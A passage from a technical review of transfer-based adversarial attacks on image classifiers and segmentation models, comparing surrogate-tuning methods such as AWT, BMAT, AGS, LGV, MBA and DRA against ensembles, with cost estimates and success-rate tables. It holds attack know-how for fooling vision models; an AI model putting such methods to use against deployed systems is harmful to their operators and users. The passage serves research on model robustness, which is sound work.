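| ResNet-50 | CNNs | 76.9 | 71.0 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Transformers | 52.9 | 52.8 | 62.3 |
| ResNet-101 | CNNs | 82.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| ResNet-101 | Transformers | 64.9 | 61.2 | 69.6 |
| Inception-v3 | CNNs | 65.6 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| Inception-v3 | Transformers | 34.2 | 41.3 | 42.0 |

AWT beat PGN by 1.7 to 9.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports gains of nearly 5% on CNNs and 10% on transformers over the best earlier attacks, but only the results with ResNet-50 match those figures. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, AWT beat NCS by less than two points.

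In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues added only the weight updates to four attacks that transform the image or smooth its gradient. All four improved against all nine targets. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the average gain was 4.8 points for random resizing and padding, and 15.8 points for an attack that averages gradients over rescaled copies of the image. Some gains differ between the paper's text and its table. For Admix, an attack that blends in other images, the text gives a rise from 62.3% to 66.2% against Inception-v3, while the table gives 52.1% to 61.6%.

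These results support the claim that changing the weights helps, but they don't show which part of the update matters. Chen and colleagues didn't test AWT without the uphill step or without the clean-image term. The benefit could come from flatter loss around the weights, which is the theoretical explanation, or from a few steps of adversarial training on the image.

In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 74.4% for AWT and 38.3% for MI-FGSM on the same ResNet-50. But PGN reached 70.6% without changing the weights, so the weight updates account for only about four of the 36 points between AWT and MI-FGSM. The updates added an average of 7.2 points over PGN against the benchmark's four transformers and 2.6 points against its three CNN targets. The best fixed-weight attack of this type, which also uses neighborhood sampling, averaged 77.5%, higher than AWT.

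### Learning where the attack should start

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* combines a similar contest between image and weights with a search for a good starting perturbation. The method is called BMAT, for Bilevel-Minimax Adversarial Transfer. Its inner problem is

maximize over δ, minimize over θ: L(θ, x + δ, y) + τ · L(θ, x, y)

where δ is the perturbation and must stay within the budget. With τ = 1, this is AWT's loss without the worst-case change to the weights. BMAT worked best with τ at 0.1 or 0.5, which gives the clean image less influence. One backward pass provides the gradients for both updates:

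θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − γ · ∇_θ[ L(θₖ, x + δₖ, y) + τ · L(θₖ, x, y) ]

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + β · ∇_δ L(θₖ, x + δₖ, y)

Here γ and β are step sizes. The first line makes the surrogate resist the current perturbation, and the second makes the perturbation stronger against the current surrogate.

The outer problem chooses the starting perturbation δ₀ with the help of another model, P:

maximize over δ₀: L_P( x + δ*(δ₀), y )

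Here δ*(δ₀) is the perturbation that the inner steps reach from δ₀, and L_P is the loss of P. A good start therefore leads to a perturbation that fools P.

To improve the start, BMAT must estimate how changing it would affect the final perturbation. It uses an implicit gradient, whereas meta-training unrolls the inner steps. BMAT assumes that the inner steps have reached a balance, where no small change to the perturbation would raise the loss. If changing the start disturbs this balance, the perturbation must move to restore it, and the curvature of the loss determines how far. BMAT can then estimate the effect using only derivatives at the final perturbation, by approximately solving a system of linear equations without building the Hessian.

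The assumption of balance is hard to reconcile with learning a start, because the start wouldn't matter if the inner steps always reached the same best perturbation. It can matter because the inner loop stops early or because different starts lead to different peaks. The paper acknowledges that the inner result comes from a limited number of steps and is not an exact optimum. It also proves a bound on how far the outer search is from settling. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of outer steps, and separate terms cover the errors in the implicit gradient and the inner steps. BMAT typically takes only two or three outer steps, so the bound gives little assurance about the result.

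BMAT restores the surrogate's original weights for every batch of images so that small changes don't build up. In its default, fast version, the final attack also runs on the original weights and begins from the learned starting point, so the weight updates affect the adversarial image only through that starting point. A full version keeps adapting the weights during the final attack.

### Separating the weights from the auxiliary model

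The researchers tested BMAT with a ResNet-50 surrogate and ten targets. Adding it to 24 combinations of existing attacks raised success rates by an average of 23.28% in relative terms. With MI-FGSM, for example, the average rate rose from 20.9% to 29.2%. Giving plain PGD 40 steps instead of ten didn't improve its transfer, so more attack steps don't explain the benefit.

However, most of the headline results use Inception-v3 as P, which gives the attacker a second architecture to learn from, and two of the ten targets are adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3. In a single-surrogate test, the researchers replaced Inception-v3 with copies of the surrogate whose weights they sampled at random from a learned range. The table compares the two versions' success rates in percent.

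| Target | PGD | BMAT with Inception-v3 | BMAT with one surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 13.6 | 20.1 | 17.1 |
| MobileNet | 36.6 | 47.5 | 63.2 |
| PNASNet | 13.3 | 20.4 | 17.0 |
| SENet | 16.8 | 24.1 | 26.0 |
| ViT | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Visformer | 11.0 | 15.5 | 14.3 |
| Swin | 12.8 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Average of all ten targets | 13.4 | 18.4 | 18.9 |

The paper reports that BMAT without the auxiliary model achieves an average relative gain of 30.17% over PGD, and concludes that BMAT doesn't depend on that model. The average success rates in the table support this, but nearly half of the total gain in percentage points came from MobileNet, and success against ViT hardly changed.

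The sampled copies may also account for some of the improvement. They come from the More Bayesian Attack (MBA), which fine-tunes a surrogate to learn a range of plausible weights and then attacks models drawn from that range. Adding MBA to PGD, without BMAT, raised success against MobileNet to 57.2%, although MBA also used a second architecture, Inception-v3, in these experiments. The single-surrogate test removes the second architecture, but it doesn't separate the effect of BMAT's temporary weight updates from that of MBA's earlier fine-tuning.

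The clearest test of the weight updates is on segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a street scene. The table shows the mean intersection over union, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions, for three of the ten targets. Lower is better for the attacker. The surrogates, FCN and DeepLabv3, are both CNNs.

| Surrogate | Target | MI-FGSM | With learned start | With learned start and weight updates |
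|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | UPerNet (CNN) | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.74 |
| FCN | Segformer (transformer) | 27.81 | 27.16 | 26.58 |
| FCN | SETR (transformer) | 38.75 | 40.07 | 38.35 |
| DeepLabv3 | UPerNet (CNN) | 4.29 | 1.56 | 1.96 |
| DeepLabv3 | Segformer (transformer) | 32.99 | 29.78 | 28.53 |
| DeepLabv3 | SETR (transformer) | 43.38 | 44.42 | 42.61 |

Learning the start made the attack much stronger against CNNs but weaker against SETR. Adding weight updates improved the attack against both transformers by 0.6 to 1.8 points but slightly weakened it against every CNN. The weight updates therefore seem to correct the learned start's bias toward CNNs.

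The largest segmentation gains are probably due more to the auxiliary model, P. With Segformer as the surrogate, BMAT cut UPerNet's score to 13.08, compared with 24.37 for MI-FGSM. But P was a CNN in this experiment, like UPerNet and the other targets with large gains. Against SETR, the only other transformer, BMAT cut the score to just 37.52, compared with 38.95 for MI-FGSM.

For image classification, the paper compares the fast and full versions of BMAT but doesn't test it with the weight updates removed entirely. Combined with MI-FGSM and random resizing, the single-surrogate fast version averaged 46.5% and the full version 49.3%, compared with 39.5% without BMAT. Keeping the weight updates in the final attack added 2.7 points on average, 1.9 against CNNs and 2.5 against transformers. This is a lower estimate of what the weight updates contribute, since the fast version also uses them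 to learn the start.

### Keeping the changed weights

AWT and BMAT can fit the weights closely to the current images because the weights don't have to work for any others. The attacker needs no large training set, but has to repeat the tuning for each new attack. A lasting change to the weights has to work across many images, but the attacker can test the surrogate once and reuse it with any attack. The two approaches can be combined, but BMAT raised the success of PGD on a DRA surrogate by at most 1.7 points.

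Wang, Guo and Wang (2024) make a lasting change by training a surrogate from scratch. Their framework, *AGS* (Affordable and Generalizable Substitute), needs no labels, and its training images can come from a different domain than the target's. They argue that ordinary pre-trained classifiers take a lot of resources to produce and are too specialized in their original task to be ideal surrogates.

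AGS uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to different views of the same image. Views are altered copies, made for example by cropping or changing the colors. A common form of the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/T) / Σⱼ exp(sim(z, zⱼ)/T) ]

Here z and z⁺ are the representations of two views of one image, and the sum runs over z⁺ and the representations of other images. The function sim measures similarity, and the constant T controls how strongly similarity affects the loss. The loss falls when the two views become more similar to each other than to the other images.

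AGS adds a third view, with a slight adversarial perturbation, to the usual two and trains the network to match all three. A second loss, for invariance, keeps the representation of an adversarial example stable under augmentations of different strengths. Like AWT, AGS trains the network to resist perturbations made against it, but it does so by training the network's representations rather than its class predictions.

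The AGS paper reports that its surrogates matched or outperformed those trained on the full ImageNet training set. The target models included ViTs, robustly trained classifiers, and object detection and segmentation models.

The benchmark gives some support to this claim. Against models other than ResNet-50, attacks made with the AGS surrogate succeeded about 52% of the time, compared with about 33% for MI-FGSM attacks made with an ordinary ResNet-50. The advantage was much larger against VGG-16 (86.5% versus 57.9%) than against PiT, a vision transformer (24.9% versus 22.5%). The benchmark uses MI-FGSM as its default attack for such methods, so the gain comes from the surrogate. But the two surrogates also differ in their training data and in whether they learned from labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much the adversarial examples contributed.

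## Is one tuned surrogate better than several models?

Most tuning methods need other networks besides the surrogate they produce. Model Alignment needs a witness model, the Meta-Transfer Attack needs a set of training models, and BMAT's main version uses a second architecture. An attacker who has several networks could skip the tuning and attack them all at once (an ensemble attack). Tuning is worthwhile only if it beats an ensemble attack that uses the same networks.

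### How ensemble attacks combine models

An ensemble attack looks for one perturbation that raises the loss of every model in the set. Wang and colleagues describe three basic ways to combine the models. The attack can average their probabilities for the true label, their logits (the class scores before conversion to probabilities), or their losses. With M models, where model i has logits zᵢ and gives the true label y the probability pᵢ(y), the attack raises one of these quantities:

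probabilities: −log[ (1/M) · Σᵢ pᵢ(y) ]

logits: −log[ softmax( (1/M) · Σᵢ zᵢ ) for class y ]

losses: (1/M) · Σᵢ [ −log pᵢ(y) ]

All three are the same with a single model, but with several they differ in how much each model influences the next step. In a made-up example with two classes and two models, A and B, all three gradients are weighted sums of the gradients of the two models' margins, where the margin is the true class's score minus the other class's score. The table shows A's share of the weight.

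| True label's probability in A and B | Averaging probabilities | Averaging logits | Averaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.60 | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 50% | 50% | 1% |

In the second row, the attack has already fooled B, but averaging losses still puts 99% of the weight on B. Averaging logits always weights the two margins equally, but a network whose scores change more steeply with the pixels can still dominate the sum.

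### The same networks, tuned or attacked together

Ma and colleagues tested whether aligning a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 works better than attacking the two untuned networks together by averaging their logits. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Models attacked | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.9 | 49.6 | 22.6 | 29.0 |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 | 75.9 | 60.1 | 10.9 | 27.1 |
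| Aligned ResNet-50 | 90.6 | 71.4 | 25.5 | 49.1 |
| Two ResNet-50s and two ResNet-18s | 93.0 | 78.6 | 12.3 | 41.8 |
| Two aligned ResNet-50s | 96.1 | 84.7 | 15.4 | 57.3 |

The aligned surrogate beat the pair of untuned networks on all ten targets. Four untuned networks did better than one aligned surrogate against every CNN, but two aligned surrogates did better still.

The result depends on choosing a good witness. Adding ResNet-18 to the attack raised success against VGG19 by 11 points, while aligning the surrogate with ResNet-18 raised it by almost 26. In the main experiments, most other witnesses helped a ResNet-50 surrogate far less. Those experiments used a weaker attack, so the gains are not directly comparable, but an ensemble could well beat a surrogate aligned with one of those witnesses.

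Oddly, attacking ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 together fooled ViT-B/16 about half as often as attacking ResNet-50 alone, and two aligned surrogates did worse than one. Ma and colleagues point to the difficulty of transferring attacks between architectures, but this does not explain why an ensemble would do worse than its own members. Part of the reason may be that they chose test images separately for each pair of models.

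Chen and colleagues provide a test with two very different networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B. The table averages their published success rates over the eight targets other than these two.

| Surrogate and witness | Untuned surrogate | Model Alignment | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with ViT-B as witness | 46.4 | 57.9 | 68.8 |
| ViT-B, with ResNet-50 as witness | 48.0 | 58.5 | 84.6 |

Attacking both untuned networks together reached 55.1%. Model Alignment's lead of about three points is small, given that some entries in the paper's tables are inconsistent. SAA's lead of 14 to 29 points is more convincing, though its size depends heavily on which of the two networks the attacker tunes.

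Chen and colleagues also compared larger ensembles. One contained four untuned networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ViT-B and Swin-B. Each of the others contained four ResNet-50 surrogates, one aligned with each of those architectures. The published averages, 71.8% for the untuned ensemble and 87.2% for SAA, rightly exclude the four untuned networks as targets, because the untuned ensemble attacks them directly and fools them at least 93% of the time. The six remaining targets are four CNNs and two transformers, PVT-v2 and MobileViT.

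| Ensemble | Four CNNs | Two transformers | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four untuned architectures | 71.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 |
| Four ResNet-50s, Model Alignment | 80.7 | 65.1 | 75.5 |
| Four ResNet-50s, SAA | 90.2 | 81.1 | 87.2 |

SAA's advantage was much larger against the CNNs. Against PVT-v2 it was only three points. Model Alignment did worse than the untuned ensemble against both transformers. Adversarial examples from the four SAA surrogates fooled ViT-B itself just 39.6% of the time. The six targets don't include another plain ViT, so the test doesn't measure whether a real ViT in the ensemble would help more against that kind of model.

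The untuned ensemble may also have been weaker than necessary. Its adversarial examples fooled ResNet-18 65.4% of the time, while those from just one of its members, DenseNet-121, did so 84.4% of the time. Averaging the logits probably let the other members' gradients outweigh DenseNet-121's more useful one.

Chen and colleagues' main results used the same attack settings, so their single tuned surrogates can be compared with this four-model ensemble. On the six targets, 11 of the 16 SAA surrogates beat the ensemble's 71.8%. The best, a Swin-B aligned with DenseNet-121, averaged 92.3%. With Model Alignment, only three of the 16 did better than the ensemble. ResNet-50 was a poor choice because, even with SAA, it beat the ensemble only when DenseNet-121 was the witness.

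### LGV: collecting models during fine-tuning

An attacker can also get several models from one by fine-tuning it and saving the weights along the way. *LGV*, short for Large Geometric Vicinity (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022), starts from a trained ResNet-50 and trains it for another five to ten epochs with a constant, high learning rate, half the initial rate of ordinary training. The high rate keeps the weights moving around a wide region instead of settling at one point. LGV saves the weights four times per epoch, so ten epochs produce 40 models.

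The attack is ordinary I-FGSM, except that it shuffles these models and uses a different one at each step. If there are more steps than models, it goes through the collection again. Each step computes the gradient of only one model, so the attack takes about as long as attacking a single network.

Gubri and colleagues compared the collection with simpler ways of varying the weights. The table gives success rates in percent.

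| Surrogate | Another ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 with random noise in the weights | 60.6 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 6.6 |
| One model with the average of the LGV weights | 84.9 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| Average LGV weights with random noise | 90.2 | 49.9 | 47.4 | 13.5 |
| Full LGV collection | 95.4 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 25.3 |

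The single tuned surrogate in the third row did far better than the ordinary network, so part of the benefit comes from moving to a better region of weights. Attacking the whole collection added another 10 to 27 points, depending on the target. Random noise around the average recovered only a small part of that gain, so the directions in which the saved models differ must matter too.

To test those directions, Gubri and colleagues took the difference between each saved model and the average in one LGV run, and added it to the average from an independent run. The transplanted differences worked 8.6 points better than random noise on average, but 7.5 points worse than the second run's own differences. So independently trained networks seem to share some useful directions.

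LGV alone beat every tested combination of four existing techniques applied to an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate. Adding momentum and random resizing to LGV raised its success against Inception-v3 from 25.3% to 45.4%. Adding the skip gradient method cut success against another ResNet-50 from 95.4% to 86.9%, but raised it against Inception-v3.

### MBA: learning a distribution of models

LGV attacks a fixed collection. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, instead learn a probability distribution over weights, from which the attacker can draw new models at every step. Their More Bayesian Attack, the MBA that BMAT draws on, looks for the perturbation δ that solves

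maximize over δ: E over θ of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ comes from the learned distribution. In its simplest form, this is a bell curve with the same variance σ² in every direction, centered on weights θ₀.

The sampled models need to be good classifiers, but random noise can damage a trained network. Fine-tuning therefore looks for a center θ₀ around which the loss stays low even for the worst likely change η:

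minimize over θ₀, maximize over η: L(θ₀ + η)

Here L is the average loss on the training images. To first order, the worst change of length λ follows the gradient g of L with respect to the weights, so η = λ · g/‖g‖ and the objective becomes

L(θ₀) + λ · ‖g‖

The second term penalizes a steep loss, much as the uphill step does in Adversarial Weight Tuning. MBA, however, applies it once across the training set and keeps the result. The gradient of this objective is g + Hη, where H is the Hessian with respect to the weights. MBA avoids building H by comparing gradients at two nearby points:

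Hη ≈ [ ∇L(θ₀ + γη) − ∇L(θ₀) ] / γ

where γ is a small constant. Fine-tuning takes ten epochs. The full method also averages the weights visited during those epochs to get the center, and measures how much each weight varied to get a separate variance for each. Li and colleagues then add the fixed variance σ² to these.

They measured each part's contribution on CIFAR-10 by attacking a ResNet-18 surrogate with 20 steps of I-FGSM (ε = 4/255) and averaging the success rate over six other architectures.

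| Surrogate | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.1 |
| Random samples around the ordinary weights | 57.4 |
| Random samples after fine-tuning | 79.0 |
| Full MBA, with learned variances | 83.4 |

Sampling alone helped, but fine-tuning added more. Fine-tuning also made the sampled models more accurate, raising the lowest accuracy among 100 of them from 90.59% to 91.91%.

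On ImageNet, with ε = 8/255 and a ResNet-50 surrogate, MBA averaged 91.3% against ten other CNNs, compared with 72.3% for LGV and 27.7% for plain I-FGSM. Li and colleagues also compared MBA with a plain ensemble of ResNet-50, Inception-v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. On seven CNNs outside that ensemble, MBA reached 92.2% using ResNet-50 alone, while the ensemble reached 46.6%. SVRE, an ensemble attack that reduces the variation between the models' gradients, reached 57.5% with the same four networks.

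When Li and colleagues applied MBA to both ResNet-50 and MobileNet and attacked the two together, the average success rate rose by less than one percentage point, to 93.1%. Success was already above 90%, so a second architecture had little room to help. None of the seven targets was a transformer. The follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), varies the input image as well as the weights.

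### Ensembles in the 2026 benchmark

The ranking differs in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where the plain ensemble averaged 66.8%, ahead of LGV at 58.8% but behind MBA at 74.1%. According to the caption, every method attacked the same four CNNs at once: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The averages include these four, which favors any method that attacks them directly, but the last column leaves them out.

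| Method | Success on Inception-v3 | Average, all 13 models and defenses | Average, the nine others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 99.5 | 66.8 | 52.2 |
| LGV | 80.6 | 58.8 | 44.4 |
| MBA | 96.5 | 74.1 | 63.0 |

The rates for Inception-v3 cast doubt on the caption. An attack that uses a network's own gradients normally fools that network almost every time, as the plain ensemble did. LGV fooled Inception-v3 only 80.6% of the time, which suggests that its models all came from ResNet-50. MBA's 96.5% is harder to interpret, because in Li and colleagues' test MBA had already reached 73.1% against Inception-v3 from ResNet-50 alone, with half the perturbation budget. If both methods used only ResNet-50, then MBA beat the ensemble of four networks while using one, and LGV's lower score doesn't show that it is worse than an ensemble with the same resources.

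In Li and colleagues' experiments, LGV beat the plain ensemble by 72.2% to 46.6% on the same seven CNNs. Their attack took 50 steps without momentum, while the benchmark's took ten with momentum. If LGV uses one model per step, ten steps can use at most ten of its models, which may have weakened it in the benchmark. The benchmark's nine other targets are also all transformers or defenses, which LGV's original experiments did not include.

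Single tuned surrogates also did well by this measure. On the same nine targets, Model Alignment averaged 54.6% and DRA 82.2%, although other tests of DRA were less favorable. None of these comparisons includes an untuned ensemble of more than four networks, so they don't show whether a much larger one would match the tuned surrogates. An attacker could build one, since many more classifiers are free to download.

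### What tuning costs

A surrogate that is reused across images only has to be tuned once, and it is then no slower to attack than the original network. An ensemble requires extra computation for every image. Attacking four networks of similar size takes roughly four times as much computation per step as attacking one, and the attacker has to keep all four in memory.

| Method | One-time tuning | Cost per image |
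|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble of four | None | About four times a single network |
| Model Alignment | 1 epoch, about 2 hours | Same as a single network |
| SAA | 1 epoch, about 10 hours | Same as a single network |
| LGV | 5 to 10 epochs | About the same as a single network |
| MBA | 10 epochs | About the same if it draws one model per step |
| DRA | 20 epochs, about 160 hours | Same as a single network |

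Chen and colleagues measured the times for Model Alignment and SAA on one graphics card. DRA's total is based on about eight hours per epoch on a V100, an older data-center card. The hardware differs, so these comparisons are rough, but DRA clearly takes far longer than one epoch of alignment.

Methods that change the surrogate's weights during the attack need extra computation for every image. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* reports 0.35 seconds per image for DI-MI, an attack with momentum and random resizing, and 1.5 to 1.6 seconds with BMAT added. Peak memory rose from 399 MB to about 1,200 MB. Attacking MBA's sampled models took no longer than DI-MI, although it needed 992 MB. BMAT's single-surrogate version also requires fine-tuning before the attack, because it relies on MBA's fine-tuned distribution.

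These timings are for images processed one at a time. In another test in the same paper, BMAT took 4.64 seconds and ten-step PGD took 2.68, a much smaller ratio. Adversarial Weight Tuning also requires a lot of computation per image, since it computes 40 input gradients in each of its ten rounds, while MI-FGSM computes one per step.

Whether one-time tuning or extra work on each image takes less computing time depends on the number of images. BMAT adds at least 1.1 seconds per image, so its extra work adds up to Model Alignment's two hours of tuning after about 6,300 images, and to DRA's 160 hours after about 500,000. An attacker with only a few images would therefore spend less computing time on BMAT or an ordinary ensemble, unless a tuned surrogate has already been released, as the Meta-Surrogate Model and the Dark Surrogate Model have.

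## Do the gains carry over to unseen architectures?

Tuning a surrogate is worthwhile only if its adversarial examples fool models that had no part in the tuning. All the methods have passed some test of this kind, but some tests were much easier than others. If an attacker tunes a surrogate using two ResNets, for example, fooling a third ResNet is an easy test, fooling an Inception network is harder, and fooling a vision transformer is harder still.

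### What counted as unseen

The table shows which other networks each method used for tuning and which kinds of targets its developers attacked.

| Method | Other networks used in tuning | Targets in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Transfer Attack | One to eight CNNs | CNNs only |
| DRA | None | CNNs and one transformer, ViT-B/16 |
| Model Alignment | One or more witnesses, CNN or ViT | CNNs and transformers |
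| Adversarial Weight Tuning | None | CNNs and transformers |
| BMAT | Inception-v3 in the main version | CNNs and three transformers |

A target can also influence the tuning indirectly if researchers choose a method's settings by testing on it, which an attacker without queries can't do. Qin and colleagues used success on their CIFAR-10 targets to compare different numbers of unrolled attack steps and different values of the weights γ₁ and γ₂ in Customized PGD. They also measured success on these targets every 250 iterations during training. On ImageNet, they changed the surrogate's architecture after seeing weak results against the targets.

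The choice of settings can matter when two methods are close. Adversarial examples from Qin and colleagues' surrogate fooled MobileNet-V3 91.8% of the time with γ₁ = 0.01, but 90.5% with γ₁ = 0.05, just below the 90.8% for AEG, the strongest baseline. Raising γ₂ to 0.05 instead cut the rate to 86.7%. The researchers tuned the baselines too, so the comparison may still be fair, but all the rates are probably somewhat higher than a real attacker could expect.

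Other papers have the same weakness. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* compares BMAT's main settings on seven of its CNN segmentation targets. Zhu and colleagues don't describe a separate set of models for choosing λ, the weight on DRA's gradient-matching loss.

### Transfer between families of CNNs

Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment is a good test of transfer to unseen CNNs because they trained all the models with the same settings, so differences between the normally trained targets come mainly from their architectures. The eight training models were ResNets, SE-ResNets (ResNets with an added module that reweights their features) and MobileNets. Three of the eight targets had the same architectures as training models and differed only in being adversarially trained. The other five had new architectures.

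Measured by its lead over AEG on those five models, the Meta-Surrogate Model did at least as well on unfamiliar families as on a familiar one. It led by 1.0 percentage point on MobileNet-V3, whose two predecessors were used in training. It led by 5.1 and 5.9 points on two ShuffleNets and by 2.8 and 3.6 points on two SqueezeNets, although no models from either family were used in training.

The ImageNet results were less consistent. The table gives success rates in percent, and the baseline is the best of the other attacks Qin and colleagues ran on the same models at the same budget.

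| Training models | Target | Best baseline | Meta-Surrogate Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 69.0 | 90.9 |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | 52.5 | 74.1 |
| ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | 76.2 | 70.7 |
| ResNet-152 | Inception-v4 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 | Inception-v3 | 86.9 | 90.4 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 | Inception-v4 | 84.3 | 94.3 |

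With Inception-v3 as the training model, the surrogate gained about 22 points over the baseline on both Inception-v4 and ResNet-152. With ResNet-152 as the training model, it did better than the baseline on one Inception target and worse on the other. Training on three models, none of them an Inception network, improved results on both Inception targets.

So the gains can carry over from one family of CNNs to another, depending on the models used in training. But every target in both sets of experiments was a CNN. CNNs build their features by sliding small filters across the image, whereas a vision transformer computes the features of each patch using information from the other patches.

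### From CNNs to transformers

A February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests many of these methods on both kinds of network. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of ε = 16/255 and ten attack steps of size 1.6/255. The attack on a tuned surrogate is MI-FGSM, unless the method has its own way of updating the image.

The benchmark's normally trained targets are four CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). It also has five defended targets, which the results below leave out. The table gives each group's average success rate in percent, calculated for this report from the published rates. The CNN average omits ResNet-50 because most of the attacks start from it.

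| Method | Three CNNs | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on an untuned ResNet-50 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| Meta-Transfer Attack | 80.4 | 28.9 |
| Affordable and Generalizable Substitute (AGS) | 84.8 | 33.5 |
| Dark Surrogate Model | 88.1 | 45.4 |
| Model Alignment | 90.6 | 59.2 |
| Adversarial Weight Tuning | 89.5 | 74.5 |
| DRA | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| GRA on an untuned ResNet-50 | 83.3 | 63.0 |

All six tuning methods beat plain MI-FGSM on both CNNs and transformers, but some of the gains were much smaller on transformers. The Meta-Transfer Attack gained 31 points on CNNs and six on transformers, and AGS gained 35 and 11.

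Comparing gains in percentage points can be misleading, because transformers left more room for improvement. Plain MI-FGSM failed about 50% of the time on the CNNs and 77% of the time on the transformers. The Meta-Transfer Attack cut the failure rate by 61% on CNNs and 8% on transformers, while DRA cut it by 93% and 77%. By this measure, all six methods lost some of their benefit on transformers, but DRA and Adversarial Weight Tuning kept most of it.

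The four transformers also differ. Visformer uses convolutions in its early layers, so it is partly a CNN. The Meta-Transfer Attack gained 11 points on Visformer but only two on PiT, and Model Alignment gained 48 points on Visformer and 24 on ViT. DRA's gains were more even, from 55 to 63 points on all four. This suggests that the Meta-Transfer Attack and Model Alignment mostly improve the surrogate's fit to convolutional networks, while DRA improves something that both kinds of network share.

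### Better attacks on an untuned surrogate

The last row of the table shows results for the Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) with an untuned ResNet-50 as the surrogate. GRA averages gradients from several points near the image and dampens changes where the gradient's sign keeps flipping. It beat Model Alignment on the transformers (63.0% to 59.2%) but not on the CNNs (83.3% to 90.6%).

A more recent attack, OPS, did better in this benchmark than any of the tuned surrogates. It applies random perturbations and many different transformations while computing the gradient. On an untuned ResNet-50, it averaged 94.8% on the four transformers and 98.7% on the three CNNs, so tuning is not the only way to transfer to an unseen architecture family.

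These comparisons leave open whether tuning would improve a better attack. The tuned surrogates mostly used plain MI-FGSM, which needs less computation than GRA or OPS. Wang and colleagues didn't combine methods from different categories, so they didn't run GRA or OPS on a DRA surrogate. For Adversarial Weight Tuning, the fairest comparison is still with PGN, which averaged 67.3% on the transformers.

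An attacker who expects the target to be a transformer can also use a transformer as the surrogate. The benchmark ran LL2S, an attack designed for ViTs, on an ordinary ViT. It averaged 85.8% on the three other transformers, compared with 84.3% for DRA. On the same three CNNs in the table, it averaged 86.8%, ten points below DRA. DRA's main advantage over this approach is that the attacker doesn't need to guess the target's family.

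### Which surrogates did the benchmark test?

For the Meta-Transfer Attack, the Dark Surrogate Model and AGS, Wang and colleagues used surrogates trained by the methods' developers. They don't say which files they used or which models were used to train the Meta-Surrogate Model. This matters because Qin and colleagues trained several versions of the Meta-Surrogate Model for ImageNet, and some were much better than others.

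The released Meta-Surrogate Model may be one of the weaker versions. In the benchmark, it fooled Inception-v3 68.8% of the time. Qin and colleagues reported between 84.1% and 91.7% on that target for surrogates trained using several models, and 70.7% for the one trained using only ResNet-152. But the two papers used different attacks, images and copies of Inception-v3, so the similarity between 68.8% and 70.7% could be a coincidence.

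The benchmark doesn't specify who tuned the surrogates for DRA and Model Alignment, or with what settings. The two methods' success rates on ResNet-50 itself, 94.3% and 96.0%, still suggest that the attacks ran on modified weights, because MI-FGSM reached 99.9% on the untuned network.

Qin and colleagues did not include a transformer among the models used to train the Meta-Surrogate Model. Adding one might reduce its weakness on transformers, but a segmentation experiment in the BMAT paper suggests that this might help less than hoped. The researchers kept a CNN as the surrogate and changed BMAT's auxiliary model from a CNN to Segformer, a transformer.

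With a CNN as the auxiliary model, Segformer's segmentation score after the attack was 30 or 31, where lower is better for the attacker. Using Segformer itself as the auxiliary model cut its score to 12.3. Little of that gain carried over to SETR, the unseen transformer, whose score fell only from about 45 to 41.9. This shows why one transformer in the tuning set can't represent the whole family, though the evidence is only indirect because BMAT and the Meta-Transfer Attack work differently.

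### Three different results for DRA

Much of the evidence for tuning a single, reusable surrogate to attack transformers comes from DRA. It was the only such surrogate in the benchmark's table that beat GRA on transformers. But its reported success rate against ViT ranges from 5.3% in the BMAT paper to 58.5% in the original DRA paper and 75.3% in the benchmark.

The table compares DRA with an untuned ResNet-50 in each source. Figures are success rates in percent. The untuned columns use PGD or the nearly identical I-FGSM. DRA uses PGD in the original and BMAT papers, and MI-FGSM in the benchmark. A dash means the source didn't test that target.

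| Target | Original, untuned | Original, DRA | BMAT paper, untuned | BMAT paper, DRA | Benchmark, untuned | Benchmark, DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 3.8 | 58.5 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 75.3 |
| Visformer | – | – | 11.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 | 88.7 |
| Swin | – | – | 12.8 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 86.4 |
| MobileNet-v2 | – | – | 36.6 | 56.7 | 33.6 | 97.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 17.6 | 92.6 | 13.6 | 20.3 | – | – |
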